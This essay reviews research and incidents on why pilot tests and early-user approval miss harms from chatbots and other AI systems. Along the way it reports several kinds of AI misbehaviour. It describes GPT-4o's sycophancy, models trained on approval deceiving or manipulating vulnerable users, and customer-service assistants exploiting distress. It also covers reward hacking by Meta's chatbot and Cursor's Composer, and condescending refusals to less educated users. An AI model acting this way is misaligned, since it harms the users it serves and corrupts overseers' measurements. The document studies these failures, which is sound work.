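As in the earlier study, the judge could subtract a point for highly vulnerable users. The average rating fell by 0.69 points, so this rule could in principle explain the whole drop. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella reply that the rule applied only to the overall rating. The separate scores for likelihood of harm, severity and safeguards used the same scales both times, and all three shifted toward greater risk. The likelihood of harm changed most, by 0.55 to 0.73 points depending on the country. Severity changed less, which makes sense because a hernia is about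 equally serious for anyone, but some people are much more likely to get one.

This is good evidence that the profiles affected the judge's reasoning and not just the final adjustment, but it doesn't prove that the new ratings are more accurate. The judge had instructions to search each profile for vulnerabilities, which may have led it to find too many. Rating the same responses with a randomly chosen user's profile would help test this. If the ratings fell almost as far with the wrong profile, much of the increase in risk would be due to the instructions.

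It is also unclear how much of the information in the profiles ChatGPT had access to. The profiles contained what users had written in earlier conversations, which may not have been available to the model in later ones. If the model had the information, it should have used it. If it didn't, the company could let it retain more from earlier conversations, but would then have to store more sensitive health information. Alternatively, the model could ask about recent surgery before recommending heavy lifting.

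### The trend across versions of ChatGPT

The share of conversations rated high-risk rose with each main version of ChatGPT's model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, although it was nearly the same for GPT-4o and GPT-5. Over that span, it rose from 11% to 29% in India, 6% to 35% in Brazil, 5% to 30% in Nigeria and 22% to 37% in Pakistan. These are context-blind ratings of 14,420 conversations that each used only one model. With GPT-5.2, the newest model in the data, the share fell to 14% in India and 10% in Nigeria, but it was still 30% in Brazil and 24% in Pakistan. Some GPT-5.2 figures are based on as few as 30 conversations.

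Users weren't randomly assigned to models, so the difference alone doesn't show that ChatGPT's health advice got worse. People used the newer models later, when they may have had different questions or trusted ChatGPT with more serious ones. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found the same order after adjusting for topic and country. They also compared conversations from 240 people who had asked health questions of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The high-risk share was 19.0% with GPT-5 and 27.8% with GPT-5.1. A change in who was using ChatGPT therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the same people may have asked different questions.

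Conversation length may also have contributed, because each conversation was scored on its worst response. If every response had a 2% chance of being high-risk, a conversation with five responses would have about a 10% chance of a high-risk score, and one with fifteen would have about a 26% chance. Newer models that kept people talking longer would then look more dangerous even if each response was as safe as before. Users would still be exposed to more bad advice overall, but improving individual answers might not be the best remedy.

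Roy Chowdhury and Garimella claim only that risk did not decline as OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT. The evidence supports that claim for these users, up to GPT-5.1.

### When some users get worse answers

A model may also answer the same question differently depending on who seems to be asking. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested this with GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B, using 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams. Before each question, they inserted a short biography of the supposed user, varying the person's education, English proficiency and country of origin. They compared the answers with those the models gave without a biography.

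On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers of English. The differences on the science questions were smaller and, for the most part, clear only for Claude. Accuracy dropped most for less educated non-native speakers. Among highly educated users, country of origin made little difference to the accuracy of GPT-4 and Llama 3, but Claude did worse for users from Iran.

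Claude refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no user biography. It told one user that a question was too technical for someone with their experience of village life, although it answered such questions correctly for other users. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 44% of refusals to less educated users and less than 1% of refusals to highly educated users.

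Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings contributed by discouraging models from answering people they might mislead. (A model trained to win users' approval could also learn to exploit the few who are easiest to please.) But their test was artificial. A language model wrote many of the biographies, and the researchers acknowledge that some were caricatures. People also rarely describe their lives before asking an exam question.

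MIT News reported the results in February 2026 as new research on leading AI models, around when the study was formally published. The models were about two years old by then. The results are evidence that this kind of failure can happen, but newer tests are a better guide to whether it still does.

### Newer tests in English

In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Llama 3.3 70B. They started with 60 low-risk medical questions, such as who can have the HPV vaccine. They wrote each question in English and Chinese, in formal and colloquial language, and with wording that suggested high or low health knowledge. With other variations, this made 4,320 prompts per model.

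The models answered all the questions, and medical reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. But when the wording of a question suggested that the user knew little about health, all five models left out slightly more information, including warnings about risk and practical next steps. The difference averaged 0.117 points on a five-point scale. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.79 points, so the choice of model mattered much more than the wording.

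*MIRA* found neither the high rate of refusals nor the mockery from 2024. This doesn't prove they are gone, since it used no biographies and avoided sensitive questions. It did find a small loss of detail, which is harder for users to notice than a refusal. An instruction to keep the medical content the same for everyone helped four of the five models but made DeepSeek's answers slightly less informative.

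Poor English can lower an AI system's accuracy more than heavy typing errors do. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, automatically rewrote test questions in the style of beginning English learners with eight different first languages. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, ChatGPT-5.2 scored 85.7% in standard English and between 68.8% and 73.7% in the rewritten versions. With heavy typing errors alone, it scored 80.8%.

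These rewrites were deliberately severe. Beginners also lack the vocabulary for many technical questions, so some rewritten questions may have lost information that a human expert would also have needed. The results are better evidence about extreme cases than about typical users of English as a second language.

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) looked at a wider range of fluency. They had a model translate real people's writing requests from Chinese into English of varying fluency, then sent 5,000 of the translations to 34 models whose weights anyone can download. The models rarely copied spelling and grammar mistakes, but their answers to less fluent requests were worse overall. Each one-point improvement in an aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, was associated with answers rated 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. Answers from a model ten times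 larger were rated about 0.21 points higher. An AI judge rated the answers, and its ratings agreed only moderately with those of two people.

Models can also respond to a user's identity when the user hasn't stated it. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added the same factual question to the end of each of 8,011 real conversations from people whose age, gender and ethnicity were known, then compared the answers of Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. Llama 3 answered Black and white users differently on a little under half of the medical questions. Overall, Black users were more likely to be advised to seek medical attention for the same symptoms.

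These differences may be small. For medical and legal topics, Kearney and colleagues chose questions the models were most uncertain about, and they counted any statistically significant change in the probability of a "yes". They measured whether the answers were consistent, not whether they were correct. If the right advice doesn't depend on ethnicity, at least one group is getting worse advice, but the study doesn't show which.

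### Differences between languages

Some models lose much more accuracy than others when users ask questions in a language with less training text. *HealMed* (2026) tested medical accuracy in nine languages and compared average scores in English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese with scores in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, which have much less training text. Five proprietary models scored only 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points lower in the second group, at 79% to 84%. The best of the other models, Qwen3-32B-thinking, lost 21.7 points. A hospital that tested this model in English could be seriously misled about its accuracy in Zulu. The drop would probably be much smaller with a leading proprietary model.

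Extended reasoning may reduce the differences in a model's performance between languages. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) found a gap between languages in the overall diagnostic score of every model except OpenAI's o3, which works through problems at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, had one of the smallest gaps.

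English doesn't always have the advantage, either. In *MIRA*, four of the five models gave more complete answers in Chinese than in English when the rest of the wording was the same, while Llama gave more complete answers in English. A company can't safely assume that a model will do worse in every other language, or that results for one of those languages will apply to another.

### What a pilot in fluent English would have shown

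A pilot of educated English speakers would have produced mostly accurate answers and few refusals. If its users had written standard English and asked questions like those in MMLU, ChatGPT-5.2 would have been wrong about 14% of the time, compared with about 30% for people who wrote like the simulated beginners. If 2% of the pilot's users had written like the beginners, overall accuracy would have fallen only from 85.7% to 85.4%.

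Unlike many harms, this one is fairly easy to look for before anyone uses the product. The company can simulate users by putting the same question to a model in different languages and levels of English, then comparing the answers. Answers that are dangerous only to certain people are harder to find, because the company must know which illnesses, histories or circumstances would make an ordinary answer dangerous.

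Both problems can affect the same person, and their effects then multiply, as those of poor kidney function and infrequent blood tests probably did for patients on spironolactone. Suppose a model leaves an important warning out of 10% of its answers to fluent users and 15% of its answers to less fluent ones. Without the warning, 1% of healthy people and 10% of people with a particular illness come to harm. The expected number of people harmed would be 1 in 1,000 healthy, fluent users and 15 in 1,000 less fluent users with the illness.

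## When early users' approval decides what is released

If a company gives two versions of a product to small groups of early users and releases the one they like better, those users have chosen what everyone else gets. A company can also use their approval to train an AI model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, each answer gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Part of the reward can be based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

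Both uses measure what people liked, which may not be what was good for them. A girl recovering from anorexia might be delighted with a detailed weight-loss plan. A version that pleases most testers can therefore be chosen even if it harms a few, who may be among the most pleased.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened.

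The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the clicks had probably increased the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

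OpenAI then ran its usual checks. The offline tests, in which a model answers fixed sets of questions before any user sees it, generally looked good. A/B tests on a small number of users also looked good. These tracked users' clicks, choices between pairs of answers and use of ChatGPT. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

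Expert testers on OpenAI's staff also talked to the model, and some said it felt slightly off. According to the company, they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether their unease was reason enough to hold back the update despite the good results. It released the update because the users who had tried the model liked it.

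OpenAI began releasing the new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday, 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million and admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

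OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good. In some cases it would add an "alpha" phase, in which users who wanted to give feedback could opt in to try a model before launch.

Employees gave a somewhat different account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on more than 40 interviews. They said the update, known internally as HH, stood out among a handful of candidates because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. They also said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. If so, OpenAI had a more specific warning than it acknowledged. The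 March version it restored was also too sycophantic, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, implied when he criticised "the last couple of" updates.

### Would a more representative group have helped?

OpenAI blamed missing measurements and too much weight on short-term feedback. It didn't say that the users in its A/B tests were unrepresentative. The tests probably included too many frequent users, as A/B tests usually do, but OpenAI would also have missed the problem with a representative group if it had asked only whether people liked the model.

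Most people seem to like being agreed with. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI model. Those who got the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25% higher on how right they had been, and about 10% lower on willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted it more and were keener to use it again. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. The effects persisted after the researchers controlled for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI.

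Some of the harm in these conversations also falls on people who never use the product. If a chatbot persuades someone not to apologise to their sister, the sister has no way to rate the response.

Another reason the A/B tests were a weak check is that they partly measured success by the same kind of clicks that OpenAI had just added to the training. A model trained to get more thumbs-up clicks will tend to get more of them, whether or not its answers have improved.

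The public noticed the problem within a day or two. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's most vocal users hated the update, and that when one of them mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT told them the idea had potential. These critics were probably less typical of ChatGPT's users than the A/B testers were. But they were looking for faults, and by comparing answers in public they could find out that a compliment that might seem deserved had been given to everybody.

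The episode is therefore strong evidence against treating early users' approval as proof of safety, but much weaker evidence about who should be in an early group.

### An experiment with users who are easy to please

Six months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown that training on approval could produce worse behaviour than flattery. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and used other AI models to play the users and rate its answers. They treated the highest-rated conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated as thumbs-down, retrained the model on them, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

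They did this in four settings where a harmful answer could earn a good rating.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Supporting a harmful desire, such as gambling or drug use | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip or event | Not mentioning that the booking system had failed | Pretend the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
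| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience soon after taking the risk | Leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | Endorse even extreme views |

Not everyone in a therapy-style conversation wants encouragement to gamble, so Williams and colleagues divided these users into "gameable" ones, who could be led to give good ratings by harmful means, and the rest. A language model wrote a short background for each user, describing gameable users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. The model that produced the ratings also had different instructions for the two groups.

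When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot still learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the researchers removed background descriptions that openly called users gullible, so other differences between the groups were enough for the chatbot to tell them apart.

Training with 2% gameable users changed the model's behavior but not its scores on standard public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests use general questions, which don't contain the personal details that set off the harmful answers.

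Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed in examples from ordinary safety training, but the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful habits, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. Its scores on the public tests improved, which could have convinced a company that the remedy had worked. They also had another AI model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped telling the obvious lie that bookings had succeeded and learned a subtler tactic, discouraging people from booking at all.

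The users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if such users exist and the model can recognise them, but not how common they are. Llama-3-8B is also very small by current standards, but harmful behaviour increased in the same way in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which is about three times its size.

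### How the average hides the harm

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are gameable, and 80% of all users are satisfied with the current version. One new version encourages everyone's bad habits. Another encourages only the gameable users and treats everyone else as before. These invented figures show the share of satisfied users:

| Version | Gameable users (2%) | Everyone else (98%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
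| Current | 80% | 80% | 80.0% |
| Encourages everyone | 95% | 20% | 21.5% |
| Encourages only gameable users | 95% | 80% | 80.3% |

If the chatbot has to treat everyone alike, the majority protects the gameable minority. When 2% of users are gameable, a 15-point gain in their satisfaction raises the average only if everyone else's satisfaction falls by less than about 0.3 points. This protection disappears if the chatbot can tell the groups apart, because making gameable users rarer then reduces the gain in the average but never turns it into a loss.

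A rise of 0.3 points is also hard to detect. An A/B test would need about 280,000 people in each group, by the formula used earlier for comparing two rates. A smaller test would probably show no clear difference, and the company might reasonably conclude that the new version was no worse than the old one.

Checking vulnerable users separately is a good way to find advice that is dangerous only for them, but it fails here if the company measures only satisfaction, because the people being harmed would be the most satisfied group in the test. The company would need to measure harm separately, for example by having a clinician judge these users' conversations or by checking later how they were doing.

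### Newer models

Newer models can pick out vulnerable users and exploit what they reveal. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 15 models played customer-service assistants with a hidden instruction to promote an option they wouldn't otherwise have recommended. In one case, an airline passenger choosing between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund mentioned that money was extremely tight. The assistant recommended the refund all 20 times without the hidden instruction, but with it, the assistant used the passenger's shortage of money as a reason to take the voucher.

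Fourteen of the models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money problems to do so. The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, which pushed the goal in no more than 2.1% of its replies. Across the nine open-weight models, mentioning money problems raised the rate of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points, compared with an otherwise similar message in which money was no issue. Mentioning distress raised it by 6.7 points.

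These models were following an instruction, so the study doesn't show that training on approval would produce the same behaviour. But it makes one of Williams and colleagues' assumptions more plausible for current systems, since most of the models could recognise a vulnerability from a single sentence and use it. It also suggests that automatic monitoring would miss many exploitative replies. Off-the-shelf AI judges identified them with an average accuracy of 62% at best, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors trained for the task reached 79%, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability absent from their training data.

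El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to win the approval of simulated customers, voters and social media users. For Qwen, all five kinds of harmful output they measured became more common. Misrepresentation in its sales pitches, for example, rose from 0.9% to as much as 1.4%. For Llama, four kinds became more common, but disinformation on social media fell, so the harm isn't inevitable. Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original model's in 56% of 925 comparisons.

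### Training on real reactions

Users of Meta's chatbot can put a heart on a message. Meta trained a reward model to predict which messages would get one (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). The company then trained three versions of the chatbot, giving this prediction no weight, a little weight or more weight alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared them in a live A/B test.

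| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its makers wanted. People often leave a heart when they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The most heavily trained version learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving. Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts. The reward model sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, because people rarely put a heart on a refusal.

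Meta assigned users to the three versions at random, but users chose whether to leave a heart, and only about 0.1% of messages get one. In a million messages, the original version would receive about 1,000 hearts and the most heavily trained version about 1,280, so the 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts. The biggest increases were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. A random sample of users can therefore produce a very unrepresentative sample of opinions, dominated by people in emotional conversations. Han and colleagues didn't report whether any of these people came to harm.

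*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports similar biases in user feedback on another chatbot. Users tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery are common. They also often skipped the button after a useful clarifying question and clicked it only after the final answer. The team did not train its model directly on predicted clicks and used them only as one of several scores for ranking answers.

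The best evidence on whether real users approve of potentially harmful conversations comes from users' ratings of Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to search more than 500,000 user-rated interactions for conversations that could give people false beliefs, replace their moral judgements or lead them to act against their own values. In all three categories, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

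Ratings were also above average where users appeared to have already adopted a false belief. They were well below average where users had acted against their own values, probably because many of these users said they regretted it. Feedback can therefore reveal harm that users have noticed, but users who still believe what the chatbot told them have no reason to complain.

This evidence is limited because each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. When they used it to choose among up to 32 answers to the same prompt, the share of risky answers changed little. Training on a broader measure than clicks may therefore avoid rewarding risky answers, though it didn't reduce them in this test.

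### Choosing versions by who comes back

A company can select for flattery without training on anyone's feedback. If it makes many versions and releases only those that bring more users back, the traits that bring people back will accumulate. Suppose return visits depend equally on a version's usefulness and flattery, and the two vary independently and by similar amounts. If the company always picks the version with the most return visits, flattery will increase as fast as usefulness, even if nobody wanted it to.

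This kind of selection is much weaker than training, because each A/B test yields little more than a decision about whether to release a version, while training can use many thousands of individual ratings. But both can change a model in the same direction. Han and colleagues found that when hearts made up a 10 percentage point larger share of a new user's first-day reactions, the odds that the user would still be active in the second week were 8% higher.

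After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI set out its aims in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It said that it had changed how it used feedback, and that it cared more about whether people accomplished what they came for than about how long they stayed. It still tracked whether they returned each day, week or month, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful.

A return visit is often a sign that a product is helping someone, but people can also return because they have become dependent on it. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have been the cause, because people who were already lonely may have used it more. Either way, a test that counts return visits would record some of the people who were doing worst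 as successes.

Making a model safer can also reduce its appeal. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and better at recognising mental health problems, but some users found it cold. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o completely in February 2026, users protested. Only about 0.1% of users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could be around 100,000 people.

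### What user feedback is good for

Users also notice things that other checks miss, so ignoring them would be a mistake. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that answers written using users' feedback fixed more of the problems users had raised, yet an AI judge preferred the answers written without it. A company that replaced its early users with AI judges would lose that information.

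Feedback works best when users can check the result. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that this retraining made the model's edits 2.3% more likely to stay in users' code and dissatisfied replies 3.1% less common.

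Composer also found ways to cheat. It sometimes issued a deliberately broken command when it was likely to fail a task, because Cursor discarded those examples and so never penalised them. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it calculated the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people are trying to get work done than in a simulation, where it just raises the model's score.

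That argument is convincing for code, because programmers usually find out quickly whether the code works. The argument is much weaker for advice about a marriage or an illness, where people may give their rating months before they learn whether the advice was good.

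## Situations that a pilot leaves out

An early group can represent the target population and still miss a harm, because people meet only a few situations during a short test. Suppose a carmaker lends a new model to a random sample of a country's drivers for two weeks in summer. The trial won't show how the car brakes on ice, even with ten times as many drivers.

Most users may eventually encounter a situation that few testers see during a pilot. If 1% of a chatbot's conversations are very long, and these are spread evenly among users, someone who has three conversations during the pilot has a 3% chance of having a very long one. After 100 conversations, the chance is 63%.

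### Long conversations

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the company began exploring the underlying model, GPT-4, in the late summer of 2022. Experts tried to provoke harmful answers over many rounds of testing, and other testers looked for ordinary faults. Microsoft then admitted users gradually from a waiting list.

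These first users came from more than 169 countries. After a week, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge* that 71% of them had given the AI's answers a thumbs-up. But in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. In *Bing*, the programmer Willison (2023) described the first days and took his title from one of the chatbot's replies, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot also failed to answer basic questions about the current year, a fault that didn't need a long chat to appear.

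Microsoft had two explanations for the trouble in long sessions. The model could lose track of which question it was answering, and it sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft thought most people would never see the second problem, because it took a lot of prompting. Microsoft soon limited each session to five turns, each a question and its reply. It said the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

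Long conversations are rare enough to be easy to miss. Someone who read 200 random conversations would expect to find only two with 50 or more messages. Testers who worked through a list of separate questions would never produce one. Microsoft learned of the problem within a week of opening the preview because people could use the chatbot as they liked, and a few talked to it for two hours at a time.

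The five-turn limit was tolerable for a search engine, but it would be unworkable for a general assistant that people use for long pieces of work, so developers of such assistants have to make the model itself reliable in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked better in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. A tester who checked only the first reply would miss this problem, because ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, but after many more messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

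OpenAI then built a test from long conversations in which its models were likely to fail. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in longer conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that further changes raised the rate of safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for threats to other people. A score above 67% can't rise by half, so the later test was probably harder than the October one. Neither result measures how often long conversations go wrong in ordinary use.

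Some dangers show only across several conversations. A person may reveal distress in one chat and, in another, ask for something that looks harmless on its own. OpenAI now has a model write short notes about serious safety concerns, which ChatGPT can use in later chats for a limited time. In tests of risks that span several conversations, this work improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. To find these dangers in a pilot, a company would have to follow the same people through several conversations, perhaps weeks apart.

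### Uses that develop after release

After it withdrew the GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It had seen less of this a year earlier, when such advice "wasn't a primary focus". A pilot before ChatGPT's public release in 2022 could have revealed little about the safety of a use that was still uncommon in early 2024.

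New situations can arise after a pilot even if the users stay the same. Someone may start by asking for help with an essay, come to trust the answers, and ask about a divorce a year later. Even if the pilot group was representative, its behaviour during the pilot would then be a poor guide to its later behaviour.

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer in one of every 1,000 personal conversations and one of every 100,000 others. If 1% of conversations are personal during the pilot, the chatbot will give about two harmful answers per 100,000 conversations. If that share later grows to 10%, it will give about 11, although neither the model nor its users have changed.

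Other new uses appear almost immediately. In the Bing chatbot's first week, Microsoft noticed people using it for "social entertainment", which the company hadn't fully envisioned. A short preview is much better at showing what people try out of curiosity than what they do once they rely on a product.

Even without a pilot, OpenAI could arguably have predicted that people would ask a patient, private and always available listener about their personal lives, and written test questions about it. But a company can imagine far more uses than it can test thoroughly, and it will naturally concentrate on the ones it sees. Early usage data would have pointed OpenAI towards other subjects.

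### Users who want the product to fail

Microsoft released an experimental chatbot called Tay on Twitter on a Wednesday in March 2016. By Friday it was apologising for Tay's "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, wrote in an apology that the company had carried out extensive user studies of its chatbot Tay with diverse groups and had stress-tested it under a variety of conditions. Once Microsoft felt comfortable with how people were interacting with Tay, it opened the chatbot to a much larger public. The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse, but within 24 hours a group of users made a coordinated attack on a weakness it had overlooked.

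Microsoft's user studies may have shown accurately how Tay would treat people who wanted a pleasant chat. More volunteers of the same kind would probably not have revealed Tay's weakness, because people who want to embarrass a company need an audience, and a private study doesn't have one. Someone who discovers a weakness during a pilot may even have a reason to keep quiet about it until the full release.

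Hostile use differs from a rare side effect. The usual calculation of pilot size assumes that each person is as likely to cause or suffer the harm during the pilot as after release. For an attack, that likelihood may be close to zero in a pilot of any size and rise sharply once the product becomes a worthwhile target.

A limited release can still attract hostile users if it is famous enough. Bing's chatbot preview was open only to people from the waiting list, but newspapers were writing about it, and some users set out to provoke the chatbot. A quiet pilot with the same number of users would probably have had fewer who did this.

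Companies can also pay people to attack a product before release, as Microsoft did with Bing. These testers don't need an audience, and they can find weaknesses that ordinary volunteers have no reason to look for. But a small team can't try everything that thousands of strangers will, especially when the strangers copy and improve each other's methods. Microsoft acknowledged in its account of Bing that such testing can reveal particular harms, but that the public will have "millions of different kinds of conversations".

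### Waymo's freeway service

Passengers have little effect on how a driverless car drives, so for most driving faults it hardly matters whether they are employees or members of the public. The roads the car uses and what happens on them matter much more.

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, introduced freeway driving in stages. In January 2024 it announced driverless freeway trips for its employees in Phoenix, according to Waymo's *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024). It already had years of driverless experience on other roads and millions of freeway miles with a specialist on board. Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025) reports that employees and their guests then tested freeway rides for more than a year. In November 2025 Waymo opened the service to some paying riders in San Francisco,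 Phoenix and Los Angeles. The first were those who had opted in to new features, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025).

A year later, on 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame on 5 November. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. After the ban, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It said the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

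Before the November incidents, similar ones in May had led Waymo to pause freeway rides and make changes. It began to restore the service in late July. The problem therefore became serious enough for regulators to act about six months after the public release, despite the long period of employee rides. The November incidents are stronger evidence of an inadequate repair than of inadequate original testing.

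Employee trips could have missed the problem in several ways. Freeway construction often happens at night, for example, so a test with mostly daytime trips would include less of it. Closures also vary, and a car might handle many ordinary ones before it meets a layout that confuses it. A mileage total, even in the millions, doesn't show how many closures the cars encountered.

Waymo calculates that its cars had 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. That is 82% lower than its estimate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes that caused serious injury or death, Waymo's rate was 95% lower.

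These figures are compatible with a serious problem at construction closures. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes a closure, and Waymo's cars have injury crashes at 100 times the average human rate on those miles. If their rate elsewhere is 0.67 per million miles, their overall rate will be about 0.71, which is still 81% below the human rate.

The comparison also leaves out freeways, because Waymo's figures for human drivers cover only surface streets. The figures count crashes, so they don't include a car that drives into a closed lane and hits nothing. They also include very little driving in snow, because the cities in the comparison get so little of it. These omissions don't make the 82% wrong for the streets it covers.

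An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, found that the gap between Waymo's crash rate and that of human drivers varied by city. The study examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

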